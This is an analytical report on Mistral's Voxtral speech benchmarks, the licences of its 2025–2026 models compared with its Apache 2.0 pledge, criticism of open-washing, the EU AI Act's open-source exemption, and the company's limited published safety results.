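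Voxtral Small's lead on Common Voice depends on Hindi, where its WER is 9.01% and Scribe's is 17.29%. Scribe is more accurate in the other seven languages, averaging 4.24% to Voxtral's 5.17%. Mistral also left Arabic out of the average, on the grounds that every model's WER was above 45%. With Arabic included, Scribe would average 10.4% and Voxtral 11.9%. Arabic is not among the eight languages on Voxtral's model card, so there is a case for omitting it, but a lead that depends on the treatment of one language is weak evidence of better overall accuracy. On this evidence, Voxtral is the better choice for Hindi, and Scribe for Dutch or Italian.

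Voxtral Small's lead over Scribe on short English audio is just as fragile, at one word in a thousand averaged over seven tests. Voxtral Small does better on five of them. Its largest margin is on SPGISpeech, a collection of financial audio, where its error rate is 1.89% against Scribe's 3.16%. Without that test, Scribe's average would be slightly better. Scribe also does better on telephone conversations and speech with background noise, which are closer than audiobooks to what many businesses need to transcribe.

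Mistral left a stronger result for Voxtral out of the paper's main chart. On audiobooks in six European languages other than English, Voxtral Small has an average word error rate of 6.1%, the lowest of all the models, compared with 15.1% for Scribe. Part of that gap probably comes from something other than ordinary transcription errors, because Scribe's error rate is 38% on the Dutch audiobooks but under 5% on Dutch in FLEURS.

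### Translation and questions about recordings

Voxtral Small's advantage is most consistent in translation. Liu and colleagues tested translation between English and each of German, Spanish, French and Italian, in both directions, using BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a human translation. Voxtral Small came first in all eight directions, 2.4 to 6.0 points ahead of the best closed model. The lead was larger for translation into English. Liu and colleagues did not include Scribe in this comparison or report results for any language pair without English.

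Gemini 2.5 Flash is better than Voxtral at understanding speech. It leads on six of seven tests, and GPT-4o mini Audio leads on the seventh, Llama QA, where Voxtral Small also beats Gemini. Voxtral Small beats GPT-4o mini Audio on three tests. Mistral made some of the tests by converting written benchmarks such as MMLU to synthetic speech, after discarding questions unsuited to being read aloud. On the spoken MMLU, Gemini scores 84.8%, Voxtral Small 74.3% and Voxtral Mini 47.6%. Mini trails Small by much more here than in transcription.

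### Independent tests

The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports that Voxtral Small came third in version 2.0 of the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index. Its WER was 3.0%, behind the newer Scribe v2 at 2.3% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9%. The original Scribe, which Mistral used in its comparison, scored 3.2%, and Whisper large-v3 scored 4.2%. These results support Mistral's view that Voxtral Small is clearly better than Whisper and close to the first Scribe.

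Small differences in that ranking mean little. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the current test uses about eight hours of audio. At 150 words a minute, that is 72,000 words, so a gap of 0.1 points is about 70 words. The firm tests models through their APIs, so the score applies to Voxtral as Mistral hosts it, and a compressed copy on someone's own computer might do worse.

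Other open models compete strongly with Voxtral in plain English transcription. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a paper with one author from Mistral, publicly compares more than 60 systems on 11 datasets. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) listed models from NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft among those with the lowest English error rates. NVIDIA's model has 2.5B parameters, about a tenth as many as Voxtral Small. Hugging Face also found that closed systems still led on long recordings, which agrees with Mistral's figures.

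### The 2026 models and their licences

Mistral released its next speech models on different terms:

| Model | Released | Purpose | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini and Small | July 2025 | Transcription and understanding | Apache 2.0 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe | July 2025 | Transcription | Closed |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | February 2026 | Transcription of recordings | Closed |
| Voxtral Realtime | February 2026 | Live transcription | Apache 2.0 |
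| Voxtral TTS | March 2026 | Turning text into speech | CC BY-NC (non-commercial) |
| Voxtral 3 family | October 2026 | Transcription, speech and voice agents | Closed |

Mistral's *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026) introduced both February models. Mini Transcribe V2 extended support to 13 languages, can label who is speaking, and costs $0.003 a minute. According to The Decoder's *Voxtral Transcribe 2 offers speech recognition*, customers could use this model only through Mistral's own services.

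Voxtral Realtime needed a new encoder because the 2025 one uses sound from both before and after each moment, so it can't finish processing a word until later audio arrives. According to the technical report *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), Mistral trained a replacement that uses only past and present sound. Every 80 milliseconds, the language model outputs either a piece of text or a "wait" placeholder. The user chooses how far the text may lag behind the speech, from 80 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds. The whole model has 4.4B parameters.

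A longer delay gives the model more audio before it outputs a word. On FLEURS, now with 13 languages, the WER falls from 10.8% at 240 milliseconds to 8.7% at 480 milliseconds and 6.7% at 2.4 seconds. Whisper scores 8.2% with the whole recording available, and Mini Transcribe V2 scores 5.9%. Mistral said in its announcement that Realtime "matches" V2 at the longest delay. That is fair for long English recordings, where Realtime is slightly better, but on FLEURS Realtime makes about 14% more errors than V2.

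These figures can't be compared with those from 2025. Whisper's WER on long English recordings is 11.5% in Mistral's first paper and 8.0% in the second, probably because Mistral changed the test.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a WER of 9.6% for the first text Realtime produces and 5.3% for its final version. ElevenLabs' closed Scribe v2 Realtime scored 3.6% for both. An application that must act on the first text, such as a telephone agent, would therefore be a good deal less accurate with the open model.

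Voxtral TTS turns text into speech and can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that listeners in blind comparisons preferred the model's imitations 68.4% of the time over those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5. Mistral published the weights under CC BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use. It trained the model on transcripts generated by Voxtral Mini Transcribe, a closed model.

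Mistral launched Voxtral 3 on 20 October 2026 without publishing any weights. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a French report that checked the licences in Mistral's documentation, calls it the first Voxtral generation with no open model. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, also found nothing to download. Customers can use Mistral's API or arrange to run the models on their own infrastructure.

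The new transcription models still use the 2025 design. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical account from December 2026, says the company kept the encoder, adapter and language model and trained them on the repetition pattern. The larger version starts from Small 4, whose weights are open, and supports 53 languages. On the 45 languages that all the compared models support, its WER is about 4%, level with Microsoft's best model and far below Whisper's, which is about 15%. Mistral released the software that standardises spelling and numbers before scoring, so other developers can reuse that part of the test, but they can't run the model without Mistral's agreement.

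## Which models did Mistral keep closed, and did the Apache 2.0 commitment last?

Just over three months after the January pledge, Mistral released Medium 3, a general-purpose model, without publishing its weights. For most of 2025 it gave away small models and charged for medium-sized ones. In December it published its largest general model, Large 3, under Apache 2.0. But even on a lenient reading, the pledge ended on 28 April 2026, when Mistral released its new flagship, Medium 3.5, under a licence that excludes large companies.

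### Mistral Medium 3

Mistral released Medium 3, a model for businesses that reads text and images, on 7 May 2025. According to The Decoder's *EU's leading AI startup Mistral unveils Medium 3 and Le Chat Enterprise*, the company claimed over 90% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mistral charged $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude.

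Willison (2025) pointed out in *Medium is the new large* that customers could run the closed model on their own machines if they had at least four GPUs. They could also train it further on their own data. A hospital could therefore keep patient records on its own servers instead of sending them to Mistral, which is one of the main reasons to want open weights. But it would need a contract with Mistral, and outside researchers could not download the model to examine it.

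Some developers accused Mistral of betraying its open-source roots. When Devstral came out two weeks later, VentureBeat reported the criticism and described Mistral as "recommitting" to the open-source community. Mistral must have planned Devstral before the complaints, because two weeks is too short to build and test such a model. Devstral also didn't help people who wanted Medium 3, which stayed closed.

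At the end of the Medium 3 announcement, which Willison quotes, Mistral hinted at something closer to what the critics wanted. It said it was working on something "large" over "the next few weeks" and was excited to "open" up what was to come. The large open model arrived almost seven months after the announcement.

### Open small models, closed medium ones

Mistral repeated the arrangement in June 2025 with its first reasoning models, releasing the 24B-parameter Magistral Small under Apache 2.0 and keeping Magistral Medium closed. In July it released Devstral Small 1.1 under the same license but kept Devstral Medium closed, which scored eight points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Medium 3.1, an August update to its general model, was also closed. Contrary Research's *Mistral AI* noted that, as of September 2025, most of the company's open models were the smaller versions.

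Mistral trained Magistral Small, an open model, on reasoning generated by the closed Magistral Medium, but users had to pay for Medium, the better of the two.

Baptiste Rozière, a research scientist at Mistral, told VentureBeat that the company opened Devstral so that developers and enthusiasts could run it privately and modify it, even "on a plane with no internet". This fits the division, since such users were unlikely to buy an enterprise contract. Mistral aimed Medium 3 at businesses, and in 2024 it had already complained that partners' profitable products did not always contribute to its own success.

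Any company can host a model released under Apache 2.0 and undercut its developer, as happened with Small 3. Mistral had more revenue to protect with Medium 3, because it charged almost seven times as much for that model's output as for Small 3's. Open releases can still bring in paying customers. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), which announced Large 3, also advertised a service that adapts the company's models to a client's needs and data.

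### Did Medium 3 break the pledge?

By keeping Medium 3 closed, Mistral broke its January pledge only if it had promised to publish all its general-purpose models, not just to use the Apache 2.0 licence for the weights it chose to publish.

Mistral had also reserved the right to sell models with specialised capabilities, such as more speed or context, but Medium 3 hardly fits that exception. The model's documentation page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3*, gives a context window of 128,000 tokens, the same as that of Small 3.1, which Mistral had released openly seven weeks earlier. Medium 3 is also unlikely to be faster than Small 3.1, because it needs four GPUs and Small 3.1 can run on one.

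The closed versions of Magistral and Devstral are easier to defend because programming is a speciality, and reasoning arguably was one in mid-2025, when Mistral still built separate models for it. Mistral also released an open version of Devstral, which neither reading of the commitment required.

### Four releases, three kinds of licence

From December 2025 Mistral began to publish its larger models as well, but on changing terms:

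| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Licence | Who needs Mistral's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | 675B (41B active) | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Devstral 2 | 9 December 2025 | 123B | Modified MIT | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month |
| Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 128B | Modified MIT | Companies with "large revenue" |
| Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | About 1,000B (52B active) | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Companies that sell access to hosted models |

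**Large 3** is the strongest evidence that Mistral meant its January commitment to Apache 2.0. The company called it its most capable model to date and released the base and instruction-tuned versions under Apache 2.0, whereas the previous Large models had carried the research-only MRL. On launch day it ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Few people could run it at home, because its weights take about 338 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, and Mistral recommended a server with eight data-centre GPUs. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and other hosts offered it from the first day, and Apache 2.0 does not require them to pay Mistral.

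**Devstral 2** followed a week later. Mistral AI's launch announcement, *Introducing* (2025), described the 123B model and its 24B companion, Devstral Small 2, as "open-source and permissively licensed". That is true of the small model, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, but the larger one comes with Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025). The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Mistral added a condition that withdraws all rights from any user whose company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the preceding month, or about $240 million a year.

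The condition restricts more than commercial use by big companies. It covers "any rights" and applies to employees, so on a literal reading an engineer at a large bank isn't allowed to experiment with Devstral 2 at home. The old MRL would have allowed that as personal research. The word "employer" may also cover large universities. A growing start-up loses its rights the month after it crosses the threshold, and it can't switch to someone else's fine-tuned version, because the cap covers all derivatives. It must then either pay for Mistral's hosted service or ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral grants at its "sole discretion".

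Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, lists Devstral 2 among models whose licences do not meet the non-profit Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source. That definition rules out discrimination against particular groups of users. Devstral Small 2 is a reasonable substitute for companies above the cap. In Mistral's tests, it resolves 68.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.2% for Devstral 2, a difference of 21 problems out of 500.

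Unlike Devstral 2, a coding model, **Medium 3.5** fell within the January pledge. It combines chat, reasoning and programming, and Mistral made it the default in its chatbot. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* described its licence as a break with the Apache 2.0 terms of Large 3 and Small 4, which Mistral had released only six weeks before. Mistral AI's official model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, allows commercial use "with exceptions for companies with large revenue" but gives no figure. The threshold may be the same $20 million a month as for Devstral 2, since the licence has the same name.

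With Medium 3.5, Mistral therefore broke the pledge on both readings, because it released the weights of a general-purpose model under a modified MIT licence instead of Apache 2.0. In practice, most users were still better off than with Medium 3, whose weights they could not download. Devstral 2, also under the modified MIT licence, likewise replaced a closed model, Devstral Medium.

The terms did become tighter with **Large 4**, which replaced a model that had been under Apache 2.0. Mistral opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) counted six uses of "open-weight" in the announcement, while Mistral's documentation listed the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Mistral released the weights on 29 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had used the interval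 for three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%.

According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the new licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, including for profit, with one exception. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence for any commercial use. Such a business gives customers access to a model through an API or hosted endpoint and lets them largely control its inputs, settings or training data. A firm that builds Large 4 into a fixed feature of its own software is exempt. The boundary is unclear for products that let customers write prompts freely, because the licence does not define how much control counts as "meaningful".

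Mistral had moved the restriction from large companies to companies that compete with its own hosting service. Large 4's licence lets a large bank run the model internally without asking Mistral, but doesn't let a small cloud company sell access to it. Under Devstral 2's licence, the cloud company can sell access, but the bank cannot use the model at all. The Chinese developer Moonshot had put a similar hosting clause in its Kimi K3 licence three months earlier, but that clause applies only above $20 million in yearly revenue, while Mistral's has no minimum. Mistral itself seems to sell hosted access to other developers' open models. Its documentation page for Medium 3.5, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), also lists models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

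Medium 3.5 was the flagship only briefly. According to that page, Mistral deprecated it on 31 October, two days after publishing Large 4's weights, and recommends Large 4 instead. Large companies that could not use Medium 3.5 freely can now use Large 4, provided they do not sell model hosting.

Cornelißen reports that Large 4 scored 26 points on Artificial Analysis' general index, behind two Chinese open models with 32 each and the best closed model with 59. Mistral's claim that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for coding had more support, since it led the open models on Terminal-Bench by one point. But Kimi K3.1 Pro leads that test overall with 67%, and Moonshot was planning to publish its weights by 4 November.

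In *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, Mistral AI said it was committed to "building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". This promise is broader than the one from January 2025 because it clearly covers the best models, but it is also weaker because "openly" does not specify a licence.

### The charge of open-washing

Other critics object even to the models under Apache 2.0. Writing for the European Open Source AI Index, a database that compares how much developers disclose, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of "open-washing" on the day it released Large 3. He argued that the company blurs the difference between open weights and open source. It publishes the finished parameters but withholds the training data. Without that data, outsiders can't properly evaluate the model or check that it complies with the law. In his view, such releases also draw attention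 away from more open projects like Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers provide access to their data.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) found the model's weights but no training code, no paper and no information about the pretraining or fine-tuning data. Mistral did publish a paper about the architecture of Ministral 3, the family of smaller models it released on the same day.

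Mistral is as secretive about its closed models as it is about those whose weights it publishes. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on disclosure, gave Medium 3 zero on all twenty questions about training data and zero for disclosure of the computing power and energy used to train it. The report quotes Mistral's help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets". On those pages, Mistral describes the datasets and training methods as proprietary assets. The secrecy makes commercial sense because Mistral makes its money partly from models that competitors could copy more easily with that information.

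Outsiders have measured Mistral's models on many tests, so Liesenfeld goes too far in calling true evaluation impossible. But outsiders can't rule out that a model saw the test questions in training, as may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. His point about legal compliance is stronger, because a copyright holder can't tell which books Mistral used by examining a model's 675 billion parameters.

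The case for open weights rests on benefits that don't require the training data. A user can run the model on private servers, adapt it and keep it after the developer withdraws it. Liesenfeld concedes that Large 3 helps with local control of data and fills a gap for powerful European models. He offers no evidence that the model takes users or money from Apertus.

Even so, his complaint about language is fair. Microsoft, which sells access to Large 3, marketed the model as "fully open" and promised "reproducible results". Nobody outside Mistral can reproduce the model, though someone with the weights can repeat a test of it.

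### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or supply it to businesses that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, which is a small part of what Liesenfeld wants. The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

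Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption if it sets limits that apply above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses. Revenue caps are not listed, but they work in the same way. Devstral 2's licence requires companies above a revenue threshold to reach a commercial agreement with Mistral, so the model almost certainly forfeits the exemption, and a similar cap on Medium 3.5 would have the same effect. Large 4's hosting clause, under which one type of business needs a separate licence, probably disqualifies it too. Large 3 and Small 4 can qualify under Apache 2.0 if they do not pose systemic risk.

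Losing the exemption may make little difference to Mistral, which must prepare the same documents for its closed models anyway. When it launched Large 3, it already offered customers technical documentation through an "AI Governance Hub".

### Published safety tests

Mistral reported no safety results when it announced Small 3, Large 3 or Devstral 2, and the technical report on the first Devstral has none either. This fits the company's policy of leaving safety measures to users of its open models.

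A VentureBeat report seems to suggest otherwise, quoting Rozière as saying that Mistral specialised Devstral with "safety and reinforcement learning techniques". He probably said "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), which the technical report describes, rather than "safety". The same quotation contains another apparent transcription error, "small tree control", where he must have meant Small 3.1.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful hacking-related requests drawn from three public sets of test prompts, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures cover only one kind of misuse, and Large 4's figure applies to the model as released. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it to refuse less.

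Cornelißen adds that Mistral has warned since the preview that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems. The company plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. It can update the model on its own API, but people who run a downloaded copy will get the changes only if they install a new version.
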